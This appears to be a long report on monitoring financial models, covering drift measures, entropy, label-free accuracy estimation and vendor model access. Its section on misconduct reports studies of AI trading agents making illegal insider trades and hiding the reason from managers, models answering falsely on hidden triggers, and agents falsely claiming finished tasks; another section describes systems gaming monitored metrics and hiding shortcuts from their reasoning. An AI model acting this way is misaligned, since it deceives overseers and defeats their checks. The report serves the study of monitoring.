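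No other measure of inputs or scores would have detected the extra defaults, because a fixed model gives the same applicants the same scores. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans from 2008, used it to score the loans of the next ten years, and tracked the PSI of the scores, the PSI of the inputs, output entropy and the model's confidence. None of these four measures changed when Solozobov reversed up to 25% of the repayment outcomes without changing the applicants' data.

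The unaltered data are more informative, because they show how the monitors behaved under real changes in the economy and in lending standards.

| Year | Default rate | PSI of scores | Combined alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13% | 0.01 | Low |
| 2011 | 15% | 0.24 | Critical |
| 2013 | 16% | 1.03 | Critical |
| 2015 | 20% | 0.62 | Critical |
| 2017 | 27% | 0.82 | Critical |

The alert reached its highest level in 2011 and stayed there while the default rate rose from 15% to 27%, so a risk manager who relied on these alerts could not have told 2011 from 2017. The PSI peaked in 2013, when defaults were still fairly low. A higher default rate doesn't prove that the model was wrong, since the model may have predicted the rise. Few lenders would keep a model unchanged for ten years, which is why Solozobov calls the test a stress test.

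### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy directly. The simplest, confidence-based performance estimation, assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If a bank lets through 1,000 payments with a fraud probability of 2% each, it should expect to have missed 20 frauds. For the lender above, this method correctly gives 266 defaults among the safer applicants, but it gives 395 instead of 605 after living costs rise. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the problem circular. The method needs a calibrated model, but concept drift undoes calibration, so the estimate is usually too optimistic after drift, when the firm needs it most.

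*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to estimate a model's error rate from its confidence scores without assuming that those scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose a fraud model misclassifies 5% of past payments whose outcomes the bank knows. The bank finds the confidence threshold that puts 5% of those payments below it, say 80%. If the model's confidence is below 80% for 9% of next month's payments, the estimated error rate is 9%. Entropy can replace confidence in this calculation. On image and text classifiers, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

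The same paper proves that no such method can work for every kind of change. A firm could know everything about its old data and the exact distribution of its new inputs, and still be unable to calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data. It would also need to know enough about what had changed to determine the new relation between inputs and outcomes.

The earlier example of borrowers with long and short credit histories shows how much the assumption matters. At the start, 20% of borrowers had short histories. Their default rate was 6%, compared with 2% for the others and 2.8% overall. Suppose the share with short histories rises to 22% the next month. If each group's default rate is unchanged, the overall rate will be 22% × 6% + 78% × 2%, or about 2.9%.

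But the share of applicants with short histories may have risen because more of the applicants are people who will default. In the old data, 42.9% of defaulters and 19.3% of everyone else had short histories. If those two percentages still hold and x is the new default rate, 42.9% × x + 19.3% × (1 − x) must equal the new share, 22%, which makes x about 11%. The data on applicants fit both explanations equally well, and one implies nearly four times as many defaults as the other.

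Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same shift can come from new customers or from a broken data feed, which affect the model differently. Their method reproduces each kind of change on older data with known outcomes. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of the model's performance and of the benefit of a repair.

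In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at J.P. Morgan train a second model to predict how wrong the main model will be on each case. They use old cases with known outcomes to choose a threshold above which the main model's error is probably large, then raise an alarm if the share of cases above it rises by more than chance would explain. The second model's estimates don't need to be very accurate, because it only has to rank most cases in roughly the right order.

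The tests applied 7,273 artificial shifts to data on house prices, bike hire, home-equity credit and health. The method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data with real differences between US states and years, it caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Its guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases that look error-prone but turn out fine do not become more common. It also could not detect the lender's extra defaults, because the second model would receive the same applicants as before.

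These results depend heavily on how harm is defined. Amoukou and colleagues built the shifts around groups that the main models had seldom encountered in training, yet even when harm was calculated from the true errors, only 41% of the shifts counted as harmful based on the share of large errors, and 17% based on the average error. Their work and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) both measure harm by the running average of errors since monitoring began, so a late failure is slow to show up. If a model is wrong 5% of the time for 90 days and 10% of the time after that, its running average takes another 23 days to pass 6%.

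### Which detectors find the harmful shifts

Early comparisons mostly tested whether a method could detect a shift. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried several methods on images and found that comparing the distributions of a classifier's outputs worked best. This method detected 79% of simulated shifts when given 10,000 new images and 19% when given ten. Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one test, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The detector correctly reported a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before.

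Rabanser and colleagues also suggested a way to judge harm with a few labels. A separate classifier learns to tell new cases from old ones, and people then label the cases it most confidently identifies as new. If the main model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. A bank could use the method for fraud by phoning the customers behind the 50 payments each day that the classifier is most confident are new. The method doesn't work for new loans, because nobody knows yet whether the borrowers will repay.

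More recent methods measure disagreement between models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, sample many slightly different versions of a model's last layer, all consistent with the original data, and measure how far the most divergent version's predictions are from the average. The versions should mostly agree on familiar kinds of case, even if those cases have become more common, and disagree where the original data did not determine the answer.

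*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is a model trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, which a firm can apply to its own data without further training. The paper proposes a monitor called CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of the network so that its predictions on new cases differ from its original ones while its predictions on a set of old cases stay correct. These two goals conflict when the new cases resemble the old ones, which raises the error on the old cases. There is little conflict when the new cases are unfamiliar, so an unusually low error on the old cases triggers the alarm.

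Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on seven harmless shifts and seven harmful ones. The table gives averages over each group of seven, plus the result for a credit-default dataset whose shift they classed as harmless.

| Detector | Silent on harmless shifts | Alarm on harmful shifts | Silent on credit-default data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between input distributions (MMD) | 17% | 94% | 0% |
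| Output entropy | 42% | 96% | 61% |
| Distance of cases from training data (RMD) | 61% | 65% | 92% |
| CALD with the network TabPFN | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| CALD with the network TabICL | 57% | 95% | 76% |

The detector that measures the distance between distributions caught nearly every harmful shift because it raised an alarm for nearly every shift, harmful or not. On one income dataset, the model's accuracy rose by nine percentage points, yet both this detector and output entropy raised an alarm every time. CALD best balances catching harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms, but only with one of the two networks, and its lead over plain entropy is modest. The researchers chose one of CALD's settings for these results using examples of the shifts it was supposed to find, though they report that a fixed setting did about as well on average.

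Some of the alarms counted as false may have been worth raising. The paper calls a shift harmless if accuracy falls by no more than 4.8 points, a limit that comes from a statistical bound rather than from anyone's losses. On a set of bank-marketing data, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and most detectors raised an alarm nearly every time. Those alarms counted as false, although a bank might well have wanted to know about a fall of that size.

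Nguyen and colleagues also explain why a monitor of this kind can't match harm exactly. A model makes its mistakes on certain kinds of case, and its accuracy changes only when those kinds become more or less common. Without data on outcomes, a monitor can't identify those kinds, so it also reacts to changes in how common the cases are that the model handles well. All this concerns changes in the inputs, and the paper doesn't cover concept drift.

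### Credit scores in the pandemic

The pandemic was a far larger change for lenders' models than most of these. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88% of UK bank assets, and around 35% of them reported that Covid had made their machine-learning models perform worse (*How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). Almost every bank's data must have changed that spring, so the other banks either had models that coped or didn't yet know, since five months was too short to observe one-year default rates. The published figures don't show how much performance fell or separate fraud models from lending models. Fraud models faced a different difficulty, because a customer who suddenly did all their shopping online could resemble a thief with stolen card details.

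In the United States, changes in credit scores were misleading. Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), a New York Fed article, reports that between March 2020 and spring 2021 the average score rose by 14 points among mortgage borrowers who had paused their payments and by 7 points among those who had not. For borrowers who started below 620, the rise was 57 points. A PSI would have detected a shift that large, but a lender would have taken it as a sign that borrowers had become less risky.

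Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, attribute the rise in credit scores largely to a relief law that made lenders report paused loans as "current", so people who were not paying looked like people who were. The Boston Fed's *Why did credit scores rise for households with low credit ratings* (2021) puts more weight on lower use of credit cards. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for risk. Paying down a card improves a borrower's position, at least for a while, whereas reporting a paused mortgage as current hides the risk that the borrower will not repay.

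Outcomes were misleading too. In spring 2021 only 0.9% of mortgage borrowers were seriously behind, compared with about 1.3% before the pandemic, so a model that predicted the old rate would have seemed too cautious. Yet more than 70% of those still in payment pauses that March were making no payments. The New York Fed economists calculated that the rate could reach about 3.8% if all of them fell seriously behind once the pauses ended, though the economists did not expect all of them to do so.

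Lenders seem to have distrusted the better scores. Goodman and colleagues found that applications by people with low scores succeeded much less often early in the pandemic and that success rates stayed low afterwards. On balance, banks also reported tightening their standards. They knew about the relief law, which no drift measure takes into account. Credit-card delinquencies began to rise at the end of 2021, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise in Credit Card* (2023).

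### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website, also bought homes, made light repairs and resold them. It based its offers on an algorithm's forecast of what each home would sell for several months later. In its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow reported buying 9,680 homes and selling 3,032. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 per home bought that quarter, because it had paid more than it now expected to get back. It closed the home-buying business and planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

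A drift alarm that monitored the features of the homes would probably not have gone off, since houses in Phoenix had the same bedrooms and floor areas as before. But the relation between a house and its price had changed. Zillow could detect this before the homes sold by comparing what it had paid for each one with its latest estimate of the resale price, which is how it arrived at the write-down. An earlier sign came in the spring, when homes sold for more than Zillow had forecast and its profits beat expectations. A calibration check that treats errors in both directions alike would have flagged those months, although few managers investigate a model when its errors increase profits.

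Zillow's model may not have been the main problem. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a 2021 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, described managers who raised offers to speed up buying, despite staff concerns that the company was paying too much. If that account is right, a better alarm would have changed little, because staff had already objected and the algorithm alone no longer set the contract price.

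### Why most alarms are false

Warnings are easier to ignore if most earlier ones were wrong. Suppose a bank checks 50 models on each of 250 working days, or 12,500 checks a year, and ten of those checks coincide with a real problem. The monitor detects 90% of real problems and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other checks.

| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real problem | 10 | 9 |
| No problem | 12,490 | 125 |
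| Total | 12,500 | 134 |

Only 9 of the 134 alarms, about 7%, are real. Catching all ten problems would raise that share only to 7.4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.07%. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025), written at American Express, describes controlling false positives as extremely challenging when a firm regularly checks very large data sets and outcomes arrive late. The paper's own detector did well, but this was in simulations.

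Alarms may still be worth investigating when only 7% of them find a real problem. If each takes an analyst four hours, the bank spends 536 hours a year on 134 alarms and catches nine problems, any one of which could cost more than the analyst's salary. The benefit is lost if analysts stop looking carefully after 30 false alarms in a row.

### Making alarms more useful

Combining signals can reduce false alarms. If the bank acts only when two independent monitors, each as good as the one above, both raise an alarm, it catches 81% of problems and gets about one false alarm a year, so nearly nine in ten alarms are real. But monitors that use the same inputs are not independent. If half of one monitor's false alarms also set off the other, about 62 false alarms a year remain, and only 11% of alarms are real. A firm gains most by pairing signals that fail for different reasons, such as PSI with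 early arrears, or an entropy measure with a few cases checked by hand.

A firm can also grade alarms by how much money is at stake. The lender with safer applicants could note beside its PSI of 0.27 that expected losses had fallen by £390,000, and leave the alarm until the monthly meeting. Grading by money is better than counting how many monitors have gone off, which is how Solozobov's alert level got stuck at "critical". It doesn't help the lender with the hidden rise in defaults, because no alarm went off there. That lender needs data on outcomes, or at least on early arrears.

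The measure itself can also fail. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (Flanagan, Das and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 ways that measures of generative AI, including scores given by human experts, can fail. Most of the team were at the US bank BNY.

| Category | Ways a measure can fail |
|---|---|
| Data | Inputs move away from the data used to set up the measure; experts change their view of what counts as correct |
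| Model | Scores shift between versions and hide a real decline; tiny changes to an input swing the result |
| Process and annotation | Reviewers apply the rules unevenly, score generously to get a model approved, judge it against the wrong purpose, or check too few cases |
| Governance and compliance | Nobody recorded the definition; the person who understood it left; outsiders can't interpret it; it doesn't fit current rules |
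| Ethics and reputation | The measure scores some groups unfairly low |

The paper rates three of these as both likely and damaging: moving inputs, missing documentation and the loss of staff who knew why the bank chose the measure. The ratings are the judgement of experts at one bank, not measurements, so other firms can use them only as a starting point. The last two have nothing to do with statistics, but they matter because a threshold of 0.25 that nobody can explain is hard to defend when it triggers an alarm, and just as hard to change.

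A lender with old records can test whether its past alarms coincided with more defaults than predicted. It takes the most recent 24 months of loans whose outcomes are complete, and marks the months in which the monitor raised an alarm and the months in which defaults clearly exceeded the prediction. Suppose four months were bad, and the monitor raised an alarm in three of them and in ten of the 20 good months. Then 23% of alarms fell in a bad month, compared with the 17% expected if the lender had picked months at random. With only four bad months, that small difference could be due to chance.

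## Can a system fail while its entropy stays low?

Entropy measures only how spread out a distribution is, so a system can fail without becoming uncertain or disordered, as supporters of entropy monitoring expect it to. It can be certain and wrong, or reverse its decisions without becoming less certain. A system can also rightly become less certain when the world is harder to predict.

### Certain and wrong

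Suppose a bank asks a language model ten times whether a borrower has broken the debt limit in its loan contract, and the model answers "no" every time, so the semantic entropy is zero. All ten answers may still be wrong if the contract counts leases as debt and the model left them out. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested this problem with 456 questions that depended on a definition the model didn't have. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered each question ten times, and the entropy of its answers separated wrong from right with an AUC of only 0.62.

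A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it consistently answers correctly in another setting. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected general-knowledge questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again in a slightly different setting, such as a child wanting help with a school project. Between 10 and 40% of the resulting wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), put the range at 9 to 43%.

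"Certain" is too strong a word for some of these cases, because the threshold for one Mistral model was a probability of only 50%. But in the instruction-tuned version of that model, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of 90% or more.

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026), a paper from the fund manager Vanguard, reports the most relevant measurements for finance. The study took 800 questions from professional finance exams and company reports and altered each in up to ten ways, for example by rewording it or reordering the options. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the different versions, and an entropy-based score measured how well the answers agreed.

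| Agreement | Cases | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.8 or more) | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Low | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 23,170 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

This table supports both sides of the dispute. Low agreement is a useful warning, since answers with low agreement were almost six times as likely to be wrong. But 60% of all errors were in the high-agreement group, which a monitor would let through. In 78% of those high-agreement errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every altered version. On calculations from company reports, 83% of errors had high agreement.

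Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's default answer. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors. The AUC can fall below 0.5 because consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some right answers vary. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones. If that pattern continues, entropy will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

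### How training makes models overconfident

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Pretraining tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities, but the later training often worsens their calibration.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) at Apple explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose the model gives its preferred answers a probability of 70%, but they are right only 60% of the time. If there are two possible answers, the average penalty is

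−0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 = 1.00 bits

At a probability of 60%, the penalty would be 0.97 bits, so training pushes the probability down towards the true frequency.

A reward for correct answers has a different effect. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability q and the other answer the rest of the time, it is right with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to give the same answer every time. Its entropy falls to zero, but it is still wrong 40% of the time.

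Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models were reliably calibrated only if they had not had the later training and answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. The paper attributes the effect of reasoning to the fact that the model cannot predict its answer before working it out.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B by rewarding it for correct mathematics. During training, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Under such a reward, a model that varies among several correct responses scores as well as one that always gives the same correct response, so the paper's proof goes slightly too far in concluding that the best strategy is to put all probability on a single one. Semantic entropy is still zero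 if the varied responses all contain the same final answer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after the later training, on 22,267 factual questions. The number of near-certain wrong answers, meaning those with a probability of at least 95%, rose 10- to 35-fold, partly because the tuned models were near-certain more often, including when they were right. A fairer figure is the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, which rose from 3–4% to 11–26%. The AUC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51. Five remedies that need no retraining, including an entropy threshold, removed at most about 8% of the near-certain errors when they had to keep 97% of the right answers.

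Changing a model's settings can even reverse what a signal means. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability was a sign of a correct answer with reasoning off, but of an error with reasoning on. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so a bank might well switch it on without realising that its monitor's signal had reversed.

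Developers can repair some of this damage. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each answer and rewarded that statement separately. This cut the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and kept the gains in accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that accuracy and calibration can improve together if developers train for both. A firm using a model trained by Ma's method should monitor the stated confidence, because the separate reward applies to that statement and not to the answer's probabilities.

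### The same entropy in the opposite direction

Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants, and after a faulty update it approves 30%. The entropy of its decisions is the same before and after:

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits

The PSI is 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.68, far above the usual threshold of 0.25.

| Change | Decision entropy before | Decision entropy after | PSI of decisions |
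|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals fall from 70% to 30% | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0.68 |
| Approvals fall from 70% to 50% | 0.88 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.17 |
| Approvals stay at 70% but go to the wrong people | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0 |

If the approval rate fell gradually from 70% to 30%, entropy would rise to 1 bit as the rate reached 50%, then return to its original level by 30%, when the approval rate was furthest from normal.

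The entropy of individual decisions has the same weakness, so it would also miss a software fault that swapped the probabilities of default and repayment.

PSI does not help in the last row of the table if the lender calculates it only from decisions. The lender would have to compare the scores or incomes of approved applicants with those of applicants approved earlier, or wait for borrowers to fall into arrears.

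### When uncertainty should rise

In a market shock, a sound model should become less certain. Suppose two trading models forecast whether tomorrow's share price will be within 2% of today's, more than 2% higher or more than 2% lower. On calm days these outcomes occur 80, 10 and 10% of the time. During a shock the frequencies change to 40, 30 and 30%. One model adjusts its forecast, while the other continues to predict 80, 10 and 10%.

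| | Calm days, either model | Shock, adjusted model | Shock, unadjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the forecast | 0.92 bits | 1.57 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Average surprise | 0.92 bits | 1.57 bits | 2.12 bits |

A monitor that flags high entropy would flag the model that works and miss the one that doesn't. The second row shows a better check, which compares entropy with surprise. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. For a calibrated model, average surprise equals average entropy. The unadjusted model's surprise exceeds its entropy by 1.2 bits, which shows that it is overconfident. For a next-day price forecast, the firm can calculate this gap a day later, but a lender would have to wait to see which borrowers default.

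The lender described earlier, whose default rates rose with living costs, has the same problem. Its outdated model has an average entropy of 0.22 bits. A model with the correct new default rates would average 0.31 bits, so the lender might reject it under an entropy limit set in the good year.

Ma and colleagues argue that training a model for correct answers makes it so certain that it stays certain when its input changes slightly, even if the right answer has changed. This is a reason to expect some models to fail to adjust. Their tests were on mathematics and code, so it is still unknown how trading agents' entropy behaves in a real crash.

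### Would misconduct show?

An agent can steadily pursue the wrong goal without being uncertain about anything. In the 2023 simulation described earlier, GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and usually hid the reason from its manager. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test on seven open models. Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs and teams of three in 68.2%. Teams kept up the deception under direct questioning in 62.2% of all runs, twice the rate for single agents.

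Entropy would barely reflect this difference. The entropy of the choice between making the trade and not making it is 0.94 bits at the single agents' rate and 0.90 bits at the teams' rate. Training on general examples of honesty cut the teams' rate to 37%, which corresponds to 0.95 bits. Entropy therefore changed by no more than 0.05 bits, whether misconduct nearly doubled or nearly halved.

A firm would have to stop the trade whatever the model's reason for making it, but some researchers doubt that this simulation reveals much about deliberate deception. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the prompt asks the model to play an investment manager, so the model may simply be continuing a story. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a similar doubt but accepts that detecting such behaviour could still help with debugging.

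Other measures might still detect lying. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, told language models to give false answers. Token entropy fell in one model and rose in another, so it is an unreliable sign of lying. Asking the models how likely their answers were to be true worked better, with an AUC of up to 0.99 for instructed lies and 0.89 for uninstructed ones. But some models trained to answer falsely whenever a hidden trigger appeared rated their false answers as likely to be true.

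Nyoma's *Rift* (2026) gives stronger support for internal metrics. It measures how much of a model's internal activity falls outside its eight strongest directions, a quantity related to spectral entropy. In three small models, this measure was always higher for a lie than for an honest answer to the same question, including in all 40 pairs for Qwen2.5-7B. It stayed higher when Nyoma told two of the models to hide the lie. However, a firm that monitors a trading agent has no honest version of each answer to compare against. Without such pairs, honest mistakes also raised the measure in the smallest model.

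A simpler approach is to check what the agent does. *CURA* (2026) tried to detect when an agent that operates a computer falsely claimed to have finished a task. The best score from token probabilities had an AUC of 0.69, and several signals based only on the agent's behaviour did better. If a trading agent reports that it has cancelled an order, the exchange's records are better evidence than the agent's certainty.

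### Training against the monitor

A metric becomes less useful once a firm trains a system to improve it, because the system can often improve the metric without making better decisions. Entropy is especially easy to lower. Suppose a model gives "buy" 60% and "sell" 40%, an entropy of 0.97 bits. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises "buy" to 98% and cuts entropy to 0.12 bits. If the firm always follows the more likely option, it makes the same trades with the same losses, even though the entropy reading on its dashboard looks much better.

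Training can also lower a model's entropy without improving its decisions, and this can be hard to notice. If a firm penalises high entropy, the model may learn more about the market, or it may only learn to express more certainty. Similarly, penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning may teach it to stop mentioning them without teaching it to take fewer.

The firm can cause this problem without training on the metric directly. If it builds 20 versions of an agent and deploys the one with the fewest entropy alarms, it selects for overconfidence. It can reduce the risk by choosing versions by their results and keeping the entropy monitor out of training and selection.

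### The case for keeping entropy

Supporters can accept most of these objections and still use entropy with some changes, the first of which is to set a lower limit as well as an upper one. Entropy fell before the collapse in Zhang's *Silent Collapse*, and a sharp fall could also mean that a supplier has replaced a model with a more overconfident one. But a two-sided limit detects only changes, so it would miss confident errors the model was already making when the firm set its baseline.

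Each system also needs its own baseline for each task. In tests by Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that GPT-OSS 20B wrote had an AUC of 0.76 on olympiad mathematics but 0.33, worse than chance, on school mathematics. The sum of the token entropies scored 0.90 and 0.79 respectively. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to say "I don't know" does so with low entropy, so a refusal can look like a confident answer. For trading, the baseline should come from days with similar volatility, so that a justified rise in uncertainty doesn't trigger an alarm.

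The strongest reply is that entropy should be one signal among several. In *Absurd World* (2026), wrong answers from OpenAI and Google models often had higher entropy than right ones. In the Vanguard results, disagreement identified many errors in recent models. PSI would detect the lender's reversal, and surprise would detect the forecast that failed to adjust.

A second model may catch some confident errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The results of the Vanguard study are less encouraging. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors, compared with about 45 shared errors of any kind expected if the models failed independently. Some questions are harder than others, which would produce part of that overlap, but a bank still can't assume that two leading models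 will catch each other's mistakes.

The Vanguard researchers recommend checking a small labelled sample before relying on agreement. A bank that checked 200 high-agreement answers would find about 12 errors if its error rate matched the one in their study. It could then decide whether that rate was acceptable for the task.

### A test that would decide it

A fair test would measure what entropy adds to the checks a firm already has. Several firms would choose their entropy measures, baselines, and upper and lower alert limits before the test began. They would run the entropy measures for a year alongside PSI, average predictions, order limits and a small sample of cases labelled by people. Independent testers would replay past incidents and insert faults into copies of the systems, including confident errors, reversed decisions and agents that deliberately break rules. They would also include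 harmless changes, such as market shocks that the model adjusts to correctly.

The testers would then compare the existing checks with and without entropy, at the same total number of false alarms. Otherwise, entropy could appear to help only because more alarms catch more faults. The mix of faults should match real incidents as closely as possible, because entropy will look more useful than it is if too many of the test faults make the model's outputs uncertain, and less useful if too few do.

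If entropy caught 8 of 40 costly failures that the other checks missed, its true contribution would probably be between 9 and 36%, enough to justify a cheap monitor. If it caught none, its contribution could still be up to about 9%, so the testers would need more failures before they could dismiss entropy.

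## Who can see the signals, and can one firm detect a market-wide failure?

A firm can monitor a signal only if it can access the numbers behind it, which depends largely on who runs the model. A lender that built its own scorecard can inspect all of it. A trading firm that rents a language model sends text to the vendor's servers and gets text back, sometimes with a few probabilities. An open-weight model falls between the two, because its developer publishes the trained parameters and a firm can run it on its own machines.

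### Access by type of model

| | Firm's own model | Open-weight model the firm hosts | Vendor's model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output probabilities | All | All | None, or only those of the likeliest tokens |
| Activations | Yes, if it is a neural network | Yes | No |
| Training data | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Version changes | The firm makes them | The firm makes them | Only those the vendor discloses |

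The PSI, semantic entropy, hard limits and checks against outcomes work for all three types. Token entropy requires log-probabilities. Spectral entropy requires activations, so a firm can't use it on a rented model.

Vendors differ in whether they provide log-probabilities. In 2025, for example, OpenAI's interface could return them with some models but not with its reasoning models, and Anthropic's returned none. This can change with any release, so a firm that plans to monitor token entropy should check the exact model before signing a contract and again before upgrading. A firm that buys a finished product, such as fraud software, may not know which language model it uses.

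Losing access to activations may matter less than the table suggests. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rival influenced an AI system's pricing by changing how market data was presented, but not the numbers. Measurements of the model's internal activity could distinguish the manipulated runs from the others, but could not alone identify the harmful prices.

### When the vendor changes the model

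Vendors sometimes update hosted models without notice, so the version a firm validated may not be the one now running, and the firm's baseline may no longer apply. Suppose a trading agent's entropy averages 0.6 bits when it chooses between "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the firm has set an alert at 0.9 bits. The vendor then switches to a more confident model that averages 0.3 bits. If the agent's entropy later doubles to 0.6 bits, it matches the old average and triggers no alert. A switch to a less confident model could trigger alerts every day even if the decisions were as good as before.

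The vendor's description of the model may not help much. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which 2026 models' knowledge ended three to six months earlier than the vendors stated.

The simplest defence is version pinning, in which the firm requests a specific dated version of the model instead of a product name that always points to the latest one. Pinning keeps the model's parameters constant, but the server software and safety filters around it may still change. Vendors eventually retire old versions, so the firm still has to change models, but it can choose when, and it can first run both versions on the same cases and set a new baseline.

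A firm can use a fixed test set to detect changes that the vendor has not announced. Suppose it reruns the same 400 old cases every night. Even if nothing has changed, about 5% of the decisions, or 20, differ from the stored ones because the model's answers vary between runs. If the firm sets its alert at 30 changed decisions, random variation alone triggers it about one night in 50. An update that raises the share of changed decisions to 10% triggers the alert 96% of the time, but one that raises it to 7% does so only 37% of the time. To tell whether the changed decisions are worse, the firm also needs to know the right answers to some of the cases.

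A contract can require the vendor to give, say, 60 days' notice of changes, keep the old version running during that time and report incidents. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). A contract also does not transfer responsibility to the vendor. Ren and colleagues note that the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, holds a trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it gets from others.

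### Normal firms in a dangerous market

A firm with complete access to its own model would still not know what other firms' models are about to do. Suppose there are two markets, each with 20 firms, and each firm has an agent that sells £40 million of government bonds on 5% of trading days. In the first market, the agents decide independently. In the second, they use the same model, read the same news and always sell on the same days.

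| | Independent agents | Agents that act alike |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days on which each firm sells | 5% | 5% |
| Size of each firm's sale | £40 million | £40 million |
| Average daily sales by all firms | £40 million | £40 million |
| Sales on the worst day of a typical year | £160–200 million | £800 million |

Each firm's order sizes, PSI and output entropy could be identical in the two markets, and every order could be within limits. A firm might notice that it gets poor prices whenever it sells, because many others are selling too. But it couldn't tell whether the others were using the same model or had independently reached the same view of the news.

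The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in November 2026 that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if each agent worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be still limited. In the UK regulators' 2026 survey, 22% of firms that answered the detailed questions had agents with conditional autonomy.

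Lending can have the same problem. Ren and colleagues cite simulations in which every credit agent passed its own fairness check, yet the agents together disadvantaged one group. An applicant whom one lender wrongly declines can usually try another, but that helps less if the second lender's model makes the same mistake.

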